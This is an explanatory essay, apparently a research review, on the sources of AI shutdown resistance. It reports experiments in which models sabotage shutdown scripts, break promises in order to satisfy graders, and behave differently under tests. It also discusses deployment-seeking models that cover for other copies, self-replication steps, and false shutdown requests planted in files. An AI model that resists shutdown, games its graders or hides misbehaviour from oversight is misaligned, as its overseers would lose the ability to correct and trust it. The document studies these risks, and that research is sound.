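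Stronger and clearer wording also greatly reduced resistance, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of the early tests in which the prompt asked it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. All the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority over users, so this is the opposite of what it intended.

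Other changes to the wording were meant to reveal a wish to survive. When the prompt included a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown, resistance increased substantially in every model tested. This is what we would expect if the models had a self-preservation drive. But the warning was implausible, and a story about a machine fighting for its life might begin the same way, so imitation could also explain the increase.

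### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation. The model is told to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it can't do both. If the instructions don't say which takes priority, it has to guess. In their version of the test, they worded Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions in several ways and ran each wording 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to request the problem that would trigger the shutdown.

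| What the instructions said | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Also, allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Also, the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also, a newer model will replace you and you will be wiped | 100% |

The 93% in the first row includes more than sabotage. Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script. Many of these runs would have passed by Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage. But when Gemini knew about the shutdown in advance, it sometimes tried to rename the script or make it impossible to run. Whenever it failed to comply in that version, it mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its reasoning.

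The priority instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Finding no failures in 500 runs means that the true rate is probably below about 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 runs. However, when the researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setup, those prompts worked less well than the priority instructions. A model that always complies with one clear instruction in testing may still resist shutdown when given another that people would consider just as clear.

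Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test reveals a risk of accidents, in which a model misreads what people want, more than a risk of models pursuing their own aims. One reader objected that a model that interferes with a shutdown because it couldn't otherwise finish its task is following the argument from goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. The reader added that explicit instructions may outweigh that reasoning for now, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that would be useful to a model.

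One of the researchers answered that the model may simply notice that being shut down now would prevent it from finishing its current task, or RL may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results. The reader doubted that the difference was fundamental, because a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on helps with many other tasks.

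The experiments give little reason to believe in a standing drive for self-preservation, since the model always complied once the priority was clear, even when it faced deletion. Ambiguity explains why the model had to choose, but not why Gemini so often put the maths problems ahead of the shutdown or why some Claude models never did. Training that rewards only finished tasks could plausibly lead a model to resolve doubts in favour of finishing, although neither group tested this by changing the training.

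### Comparing models with more and less RL

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of RL by comparing models trained directly on task rewards, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback. They expected the first kind to pursue more instrumental goals and reported signs of this, including a model that tried to copy itself after being asked to make money.

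Such differences are hard to attribute to RL. Models like o1 reason at length before answering, so they have more opportunity to think of a plan like self-replication. They may also differ from the comparison models in size, pretraining data and safety training. Training on human feedback is usually RL as well, so the comparison is between two kinds of reward rather than between RL and no RL.

A better comparison would use checkpoints from a single RL run, so that the architecture and pretraining are the same. Ideally, researchers would also train two copies of one model on the same tasks and stop some episodes for only one of them. If the stop-probability example is right, the copy that lost reward from stops should learn to evade them, and the effect should disappear when the stopped episodes are left out of training.

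### How a means can become an end

Resistance that serves a task should end with the task, but RL might also teach a model to value staying on for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a small mistake in the reward can turn a means into an end. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. Occasionally it can move to a second state, with a reward of −1, and from there to a third, which gives a large reward *M* and returns it to the start. It can also remain in the second state.

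Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the ordinary state, and *M* is 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the developer then gives the second state a reward of 5 because it leads to the prize. Completing the cycle now earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the second state earns 5 per step, so the agent will stay there and never collect the prize. By the developer's real standard, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

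The error matters so much because the agent can rarely reach the prize but can stay in the second state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a very slight confusion between means and ends has the same result if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach.

Developers sometimes reward intermediate steps on purpose because this speeds up learning. Human feedback can also cause the confusion. People comparing two short stretches of behaviour often prefer the one that will lead to something better later, but the usual method of learning a reward from such choices assumes that they judge only what happens within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons of single steps, the learned reward for a state can measure everything the person expects to follow from it.

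An AI agent has to be switched on to do nearly anything, and it can stay on for a long time. A person comparing two half-finished transcripts might well prefer the one in which the agent is still running, simply because the work is more likely to get done. A reward function learned from many such choices could reward the agent for running.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a 50-step task and 0.01 for every step it is on, and the episode ends when it finishes. If it works quickly, it gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the episode can last 200 steps and the agent delays finishing until the last one, it gets 1 + 2 = 3. RL would then favour an agent that stalls, and a shutdown at almost any point would reduce that agent's total reward, even if it could finish the task at once.

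A model might also come to value staying on for its own sake even if the reward is correct. If staying on helped in almost every training task, such a model would score as well as one that worked out the usefulness of staying on each time, and it would need less reasoning. Similarly, the best reward signal in the grid world that Singh and colleagues studied penalized thirst, although only hunger affected fitness. But nobody has shown that RL has made a language model value its own operation in this way.

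### Models that pursue the reward itself

RL could also lead a model to care about its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever is grading it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can score well without doing this, just as a child can learn to avoid stoves without knowing how learning works.

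A reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of a model different beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behavior it had read about.

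Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The researchers used checkpoints from an o3 RL run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise therefore differed between the two copies by a factor of about 70 late in training and about 2 earlier.

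The team also tested harmless habits, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the models on average sided more with the grader as RL went on, though the trend varied between tests. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional European law, the average preference changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply responded more to anything they read.

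Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The o3 results are good evidence that RL can produce reward-seeking, but it may not happen in every run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

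One result from the Palisade test suggests that reward-seeking contributes to shutdown resistance. A critic thought that the models were acting as if a hidden grader would score them on the maths problems. He rewrote the prompt so that the model earned points for the task unless a shutdown was coming, in which case it earned points only for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. When the prompt also warned that the model would never run again, no model's rate rose above 2%.

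Those figures fit a model that cares about points much better than they fit one that cares about survival. But the critic had also made the instructions clearer, and he had tried several versions of the prompt on two of the models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got equally full compliance without mentioning points, so the result doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary obedience to clear instructions.

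### When RL favours reward-seeking

Reward-seeking competes with simpler habits that also earn reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out if it works better from the start or if the model improves at it faster. With many environments, the outcome also depends on how much practice in one environment helps the model in the others.

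Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of training to allocate. If all of it goes into one environment, a specialised trick for that environment gets up to 1,000 units of practice. If the developer spreads it evenly over 100 environments, each specialised trick gets at most 10. Now suppose that working out what a grader rewards is a transferable skill, and that practice in one environment counts 5% as much in every other. In each environment, the model then has 10 + 99 × 0.5, or about 60, units of practice at that skill. The general skill's advantage over specialised tricks grows as the training becomes more varied.

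In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could therefore win even if it started out very rare, provided the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed, and the relationship was close to a straight line when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. The essay warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that a model's task skills don't help it reason about reward and that the benefits of practice in different environments simply add up.

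In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring what makes traits spread, which leads to a similar prediction. With the same total computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for developers, who often make training more varied to stop models from relying on narrow tricks.

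Strategies other than reward-seeking also transfer. Careful planning, following instructions and getting past obstacles all help in many environments. According to its author, the toy model could equally describe other patterns of thought that help across much of training, such as seeking power as a means to other goals. Varied training could therefore strengthen shutdown resistance even in a model that never thinks about its score, or weaken it if many of the environments reward the model for stopping when asked.

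### Would a reward-seeker mind being shut down afterwards?

A model that wants only the best score for the current episode has a reason to resist a shutdown that would lower that score. Once the score is final, it has no reason to resist, like LeCun's coffee robot after the coffee has arrived. It would even help people shut it down if it believed the grader rewarded this. Google DeepMind's test found full compliance when the shutdown came after the answers. That result fits such a model, but it also fits one that has no interest in reward and has simply finished its job.

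A model whose goal is to maximize reward over its whole future would have a much stronger reason to avoid being shut down. If it expects to earn 0.8 per episode for another 1,000 episodes, it would lose 800 by being shut down permanently, but at most 1 by failing at the current task. Its reason to stay in operation would outlast every particular task, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish from a self-preservation drive.

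A company may run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, so what such a model would resist depends on whose rewards it values. A copy that values the rewards of all the copies would lose almost nothing when one conversation ends, but everything when the model is retired. A copy that values only its own rewards would have reason to resist the end of each conversation.

RL gives some reason to expect short-sighted models, which care only about their score in the current episode. Each update depends on that score, so a model that sacrificed some of it for the sake of later episodes would do worse in training. But a desire for later reward that never led to such a sacrifice would not lower the score, so training would not penalize it. Both kinds of model could therefore have the same training record. The difference also matters less in practice when tasks are longer. If an episode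 lasts a week, even a short-sighted model has a reason to stay on for that week.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish both kinds from a model that seeks reward only as a means to another aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Such a model would try to satisfy its graders for as long as they could affect its goals, and its attitude to shutdown would depend on the aim that reward served. A model could also seek a high score so that developers would deploy it.

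A reward-seeker's behaviour is hardest to predict when no grader exists. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it seeks is then undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers want. A reward-seeker might also be wrong about whether it is being graded. If the critic of the Palisade test was right, the models were protecting a score when nobody was scoring them. A model that makes this mistake may not recognise that an episode is over.

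## Does choosing which models to keep favour models that seek to be kept?

Developers train many more models than anyone uses. They release some checkpoints and discard the rest, users switch products, and companies replace old models with new ones. If some models behave in ways that lead people to keep them, those models and their successors could become more common, even if nobody trained them to survive.

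Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process is natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems. Lewontin's three conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI development meets them all. People build and customise AI systems for different purposes, so the systems vary. Developers reuse code, data and weights, so new systems resemble old ones. And some systems spread more widely than others.

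Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He expects competition between companies, and between armies, to favour such behaviour. In one of his examples, a firm is more likely to switch off an AI system that is easy to switch off than one so involved in its daily work that switching it off would cause trouble. In another, one company tells its system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it.

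A system can be hard to remove without having any drive to survive. Old payroll software lasts for decades in some companies because replacing it is expensive, and the software does nothing to bring this about. An AI system would show self-preservation behaviour only if its own actions made it harder to remove, for instance by advising its operator that an off switch would make the system less reliable. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness in his sense doesn't always include self-preservation. A system might sacrifice itself for others that carry the same information, as a worker honeybee does for her sisters.

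### Breeding instead of wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from having puppies. In the wild, an animal that looks after itself usually has more offspring, but under domestication, which animals reproduce depends on what the breeder wants.

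They define domestication as human control over reproduction. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to copy, change and release. GPT-4 didn't produce slightly different copies of itself that competed until one of them became GPT-5. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because companies borrow ideas from one another and engineers make large changes at once. Both practices make it harder for small advantages to build up along a single line of descent.

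Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could choose the AI systems that are best at killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that a drive for self-preservation won't appear by default when the people choosing the systems don't want it.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He thinks competition leaves developers little choice, because a developer that prefers a more cautious system may still have to release the one that sells. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers and face lawsuits. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft or reactors, and that its designers understand it less well.

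The comparison with aviation holds only if people can see the trait they are selecting against. Passengers and regulators hear about plane crashes, but a model's readiness to resist shutdown might stay hidden until somebody tries to shut it down when resistance could work.

### When a test changes the behaviour it measures

Darwin wrote that people can select only for visible characteristics, while nature acts on every internal organ. Boudry and Friederich quote this passage and point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance works. Breeders can select for floppy ears without that knowledge because the ears are visible. But the paper also mentions potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated, a change that a farmer choosing plants for their size wouldn't notice.

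Selection becomes harder still if a system behaves differently when people examine it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation would try to hide its selfishness from developers. But they argue that a system must already be selfish to want to do this, so the wish to deceive can't explain where the selfishness came from. If selfishness built up gradually over many generations of models, they would expect developers to notice it and select against it.

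However, organisms can evolve to evade a test without having any motives. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. The organisms could copy themselves faster if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop their copying speed from improving:

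1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise.
2. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves when they met them, so they passed the test and then copied quickly elsewhere.
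3. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards.
4. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

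Repeating the random test would have helped in the third step. An organism that performed a task half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand. But repetition would not have caught the earlier organisms, because they recognised the test inputs every time.

This weakens the reply that deception presupposes selfishness, because these programs had no goals and no understanding of the test. But they reproduced on their own, which made them closer to feral animals than to domesticated ones. Selection for fast copying never stopped, and Ofria's test only removed some of the programs it produced. Language models in development don't reproduce, so any tendency to behave differently when tested must come from their training or from motives they already have.

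### Motives that lead to their own retention

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to predict such motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start from a model's cognitive patterns, meaning any computations inside it that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training and development to retain it. To judge a possible motive, they work out what a model with that motive would do, then trace the consequences to see whether the motive would still influence the model after its release.

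Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another AI model. An agent that wants to write correct programs will do fairly well. An agent that wants reward can do better, because it will also pass tests that contain mistakes and write whatever the scoring model rates highly. An agent that wants to make paperclips for the next hundred years can do equally well if it realises that it must first score well enough to be deployed. So can an agent with a patchwork of habits that happen to suit this training, which means that these last three agents can't be told apart by their scores.

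Motives can also spread if they are merely correlated with being kept. If developers usually keep the models they praise, a model that seeks their praise will often be kept, even if it doesn't care about being kept.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the term "fitness-seeker" for a model whose final goal is its own retention or a close cause of it, such as reward. The type most like an animal with a self-preservation drive is the "deployment influence-seeker", which wants its present motives to keep shaping the AI's behaviour after release and would give up reward to achieve that.

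Such a model might not mind the end of a conversation or replacement by an identical copy, but it would have reason to resist retirement, or retraining that changed those motives. Its goal is narrower than a general wish to keep running, although the two would sometimes lead to the same behaviour.

### Why tests might spare the models that want deployment

Before releasing a model, developers test it in ways that don't affect its reward, and they may reject or retrain it if they don't like the results. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that this puts many unwanted motives at a disadvantage. In one proposed check, an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that cares only about reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove this tendency, but a model that wants to be deployed should refuse, because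 accepting would put its deployment at risk.

Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate models, 690 have the motives their developers intended, 300 seek reward and 10 seek deployment. Suppose also that the test passes all of the 690 and catches 95% of the reward-seekers but only 10% of the deployment-seekers.

| Motive | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 690 | 690 |
| Seeks reward | 300 | 15 |
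| Seeks deployment | 10 | 9 |

The test is useful, since it cuts the share of models with unwanted motives from 31% to about 3%. But deployment-seekers now make up almost 38% of the models with unwanted motives, up from about 3%. A developer who released one of the remaining models at random would have a 1.3% chance of releasing a deployment-seeker, up from 1% before the test.

Developers could make matters worse by training a model on the test it failed, or on something similar. A reward-seeker might then learn to disbelieve the developers' offer. Redwood Research warns that such training could also produce models that seek deployment more patiently. Developers who avoid training against their tests may keep finding misaligned models. They may then have to choose between releasing a model with visible faults, training away the warning signs and falling behind competitors.

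Honest tests also have a practical weakness. The model has to believe that the offer is real, but it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it accepts. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that developers will notice most fitness-seekers anyway, because a model that cares only about the current task has no reason to wait for a better opportunity to cheat. The main exception is deployment-seekers, which might even cover up misbehaviour by other copies in case its discovery led the company to withdraw the whole model.

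### What the model leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect AI systems to have the motives that would most improve their own chances of being retained. Training stops well before it finds the best possible behaviour, and many current models probably finish RL without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have increased their reward. Their behaviour therefore stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

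The order of events in training may also matter. Suppose a model tries a crude form of cheating early on and the graders penalise it. It may then never try a subtler version that they would have missed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that if many motives depend on accidents like this, comparing how well each one would do in the end is of little help in predicting which ones a model has.

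Some of its predictions also depend on how well an AI understands its situation. A model with a secret long-term goal has to tell real opportunities from traps, and if it often guesses wrong, developers may catch it or train the goal away. Mallen and Shlegeris add that AI systems may eventually do most of the work of building new AI systems and deliberately shape the new systems' motives, which would make the results much harder to predict from selection alone.

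Deployment-seeking is therefore possible on a plausible account of selection, but nobody has shown that a commercial model has this motive. The o3 experiments described earlier found evidence of reward-seeking, which honest tests are more likely to detect than deployment-seeking.

### An experiment in which selection rewarded patience

Reinforcement learning tends to favour models that optimise only for the current episode, but selection between models can work against this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes settings such as learning speed.

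In one test, each learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. At every step it either cooperated or defected, and its reward depended on what it had done the step before:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5.

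Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so each learner should have learned to defect. Without selection between learners, they almost always did. With a large population and frequent replacement, learners often cooperated. Each learner's own training still pushed it towards defection, but the outer process compared learners with one another and made more copies of those that scored higher, which tended to be the ones that usually cooperated.

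A single adjustable number determined how often each of these learners defected. They didn't reason about the future or about being replaced, and they were too simple to have a goal, but selection still produced behaviour that looked like patience.

Part of the effect came from a correlation, in that learners that cooperated also tended to have a high current reward. Cooperation persisted even when replacement happened after every step and the outer process used only one reward at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which would have raised its current reward. In a related experiment without a population, the Q-learning algorithm learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a favourable start.

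They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to its normal level in most versions of the test. With only 10 learners and replacement after every step, however, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

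In a more complicated simulation of a news service, recommendation systems could improve their accuracy by changing what users liked or by driving away users whose choices were hard to predict. Population-based training made the user base and its interests change faster, and context swapping did little to prevent this. Selection between systems can therefore lead to ways of raising a score that ordinary training had left unused, and people may not have a general method for preventing it.

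### How much can choosing between checkpoints change?

The effect in the prisoner's dilemma test required large populations and frequent replacement. Companies choose among far fewer finished models, and far less often. One way to compare the strength of the two processes is to calculate how much information each choice can carry.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of *N* checkpoints conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. For 64 checkpoints the maximum is 6 bits, because six yes-or-no answers can pick out any one of them (2⁶ = 64).

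An RL attempt that either passes or fails can provide up to one bit of information, so six attempts could provide as much as the choice between 64 checkpoints. The RL run that Reflection described had more than 100 million attempts. If the model succeeded 99% of the time, each result would provide only about 0.08 bits on average, but 100 million results could still provide up to about 8 million bits in total. These are upper limits, and much of the information from different attempts will overlap. Even so, RL provides far more opportunity than checkpoint selection to build a complicated strategy from scratch.

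A few bits can still make a large difference to a trait that already exists. Suppose a trait appears independently in a share *f* of the candidates, and developers always choose a model that has it if they can. The chance that the chosen model has the trait is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If selection always favours a trait and each of 64 candidates has a 1% chance of having it, the chosen model would have it 47% of the time. If each candidate's chance is one in a million, the chosen model would have it only about 0.006% of the time. Selection can make a rare trait common, but only if at least one candidate has it.

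Developers don't choose models for wanting to be kept, so the real effect is probably much weaker. Suppose they choose the best of 64 models on a test whose scores follow a bell curve. The winner will average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean score. If the wish to be deployed has a correlation of 0.1 with the test score, the winner will average only 0.23 standard deviations above the mean in that wish. Checkpoints from the same training run are also likely to be very similar, which leaves less variation to choose from.

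Repeated choices could add up, but choosing one model in 64 for ten generations would still convey at most 60 bits, very few compared with reinforcement learning. The choices would build on one another only if each chosen model passed its traits to the next. A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights, but it may learn from answers the predecessor wrote. Google DeepMind's fine-tuning experiments showed that a tendency to blackmail can spread this way.

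Choosing between finished models is therefore unlikely to create a self-preservation drive by itself. The choice matters more if training has already produced models that differ in how much they seek to be kept and the developers' tests happen to favour those that seek it most.

### What gets real models kept or withdrawn

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of the older model as a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. The company said nearly all use had moved to newer models by then.

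Hendrycks had predicted that people would become attached to charming AI systems and object to losing them. The protest fits his prediction, and it kept the model in the product for about six more months. But training that rewards answers people like can produce a model they will miss whether or not it wants to be kept, so the protest isn't evidence that GPT-4o wanted this. OpenAI also responded to complaints by making GPT-5 warmer, so a quality that users valued in GPT-4o could pass to its successor even though GPT-4o was later withdrawn.

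Misbehaviour can also count against a model. For example, a company might cancel a new model's release because tests show that it deceives people more often than the previous model and has trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select models in this way. A model that openly resisted its operators would presumably do badly in the same tests, so visible shutdown resistance probably makes a company less likely to release a model. The tests would work less well against hidden resistance, since a model might pass by behaving well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

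Companies can also change what happens to models when they are retired. If a model cared only about whether its weights continued to exist, Anthropic's commitment to preserve them would remove most of its reason to resist retirement. But the commitment wouldn't satisfy a model that wanted to keep influencing the world, since stored weights do nothing. Redwood Research similarly argues that developers could easily satisfy many fitness-seekers, for instance by giving them the reward they want, but that a deployment-seeker that wanted to do the most important work would be relatively hard to satisfy.

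### If AI systems copied themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money, selection could favour those that resisted being switched off. Such systems would be like feral animals, which choose their own mates after escaping domestication. In the earlier example of two program variants that copied themselves, the more persistent one dominated within days.

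A large commercial model would face more obstacles to copying itself than the small models in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. It would have to obtain its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, pay for or steal computing time, and keep its copies running while people tried to remove them.

The UK AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025). The best models then could start copies of a model on rented cloud computers and extract weights from systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Success at separate steps doesn't mean a model could complete the whole sequence unaided. But AI agents have improved a lot since those tests, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

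Copying alone would not be enough for selection, because selection requires differences between copies and computers copy files almost perfectly. Those differences could come from further training, for example, or from changes the systems made to themselves. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems might even plan their own development, as breeders plan that of their animals. The result would then depend more on the goals those systems already had than on blind selection.

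Selection could also act on what AI systems write, without any model copying its weights. Many copies of a model may share a memory file that each can read and add to. Suppose a note in the file leads the copies that read it to write an average of 1.2 similar notes before someone deletes it. After 20 rounds of this, there would be about 38 such notes for each original. A note with instructions to preserve it could spread this way even if it made the copies that read it worse at their work.

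Redwood Research thinks a similar process is the most plausible way for AI systems inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it considers this unlikely at present. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, and then pass the goal to others through shared memory. Something like this may have happened on a small scale when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler for a time on the social network X, where its earlier posts could influence later ones. Testing a model before release would not reveal a goal it picked up this way afterwards.

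## What does each source predict about shutdown resistance, and what do tests show?

A model that disables a shutdown script could have a standing drive that selection favoured, a habit that reinforcement learning rewarded, a character copied from human writing, or a goal that it can't achieve while it is off. The act looks the same in each case, but what should stop the resistance depends on its cause, so researchers can learn something about the cause by changing one circumstance at a time.

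### Four sources and five circumstances

The table shows what each source would predict if it were the only one at work.

| Circumstance | Selected drive | Rewarded habit | Imitation | Reasoning from a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Resistance continues | Stops | Continues if the scene still looks threatening | Stops, unless the model has a further goal |
| A successor has the same goal | Continues, unless the drive is only to pass on the model's traits | Continues while the task is unfinished | Continues, as in stories about rivals | Stops |
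| Instructions put shutdown first | Continues, perhaps in secret | Weakens if training rewarded following such instructions | Weakens if they suggest a dutiful character | Weakens only if the model also wants to obey |
| The setting is unlike a story | Continues | Continues, especially in work like that in training | Weakens | Continues |
| Another system faces shutdown | No resistance, unless that system carries the same traits | No resistance, unless the shutdown gets in the way of the task | Resistance if the character would be loyal | Resistance only if the other system helps with the goal |

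If selection gave a model a drive for self-preservation like the gazelle's, the model would resist shutdown even when it had no task. It is less clear what the drive would protect. A model with a drive to keep running would resist any replacement, while the deployment-seekers that Redwood Research describes might accept replacement by an identical copy.

If shutdown resistance comes from a learned habit of getting past obstacles, it should appear only when the model has a task to finish. It should be strongest in the kind of work where the model learned the habit, such as coding, and it doesn't require the model to work out who else could do the job. If resistance comes from imitation, the model should do what a character in its position would do in human writing, so its behavior should depend more on how the scenario is presented than on what the model stands to lose.

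A model that resists shutdown only to achieve a goal has no reason to resist once the task is finished, or if a successor will do it equally well. An instruction to allow shutdown even if the task is unfinished reduces resistance only if the model also cares about obeying.

The sources can also act together, for example when a model plays a character who reasons about its goals. A single result is therefore rarely enough to tell which source caused the resistance, though it can make one explanation much less likely.

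### When there is nothing left to finish

Google DeepMind found that models always accepted a shutdown that came after they had submitted their answers. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) add evidence from a much wider range of work. They took recordings of AI agents doing real or realistic jobs, cut each one off partway through, added a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as if the work were its own. Some recordings came from two benchmarks, one on repairing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) and one on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and others came from real conversations between developers and a coding assistant.

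The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. The team ran 63,000 trials across seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten points at which it could arrive.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3% on both benchmarks and always complied in the developer conversations.

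One of the six requests told the model that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. This request produced the least resistance in all three sets of recordings, although it never told the model to shut down. In the developer conversations, models failed to comply with it 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop now. A model that resists in order to finish its work, whether from habit or from reasoning, would have a reason to treat a cancelled task differently, while a model with a standing drive to preserve itself would not.

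The reasons that models gave support the same explanation. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the set, the model put the task ahead of the request. On software repairs, it said in another 14% that the work was nearly done. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because the repair was finished but not submitted. If training rewards only submitted work, a model that stops just before submitting gets nothing, so postponing the shutdown could be a habit that training rewarded. Resistance on software repairs also rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% near the end, but on command-line tasks it peaked around the middle and then fell.

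Some of this resistance was not worrying. In the developer conversations, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but picked the option to postpone, apparently by mistake. On command-line tasks, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, which can be a sensible concern. When the team removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate on those tasks rose from zero to 23%, and Qwen's to 47.5%. The researchers then planted false shutdown requests in files the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. In tests that give a model no way to check who is asking, the resistance rate therefore partly measures caution about impostors.

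### When a successor will do the same job

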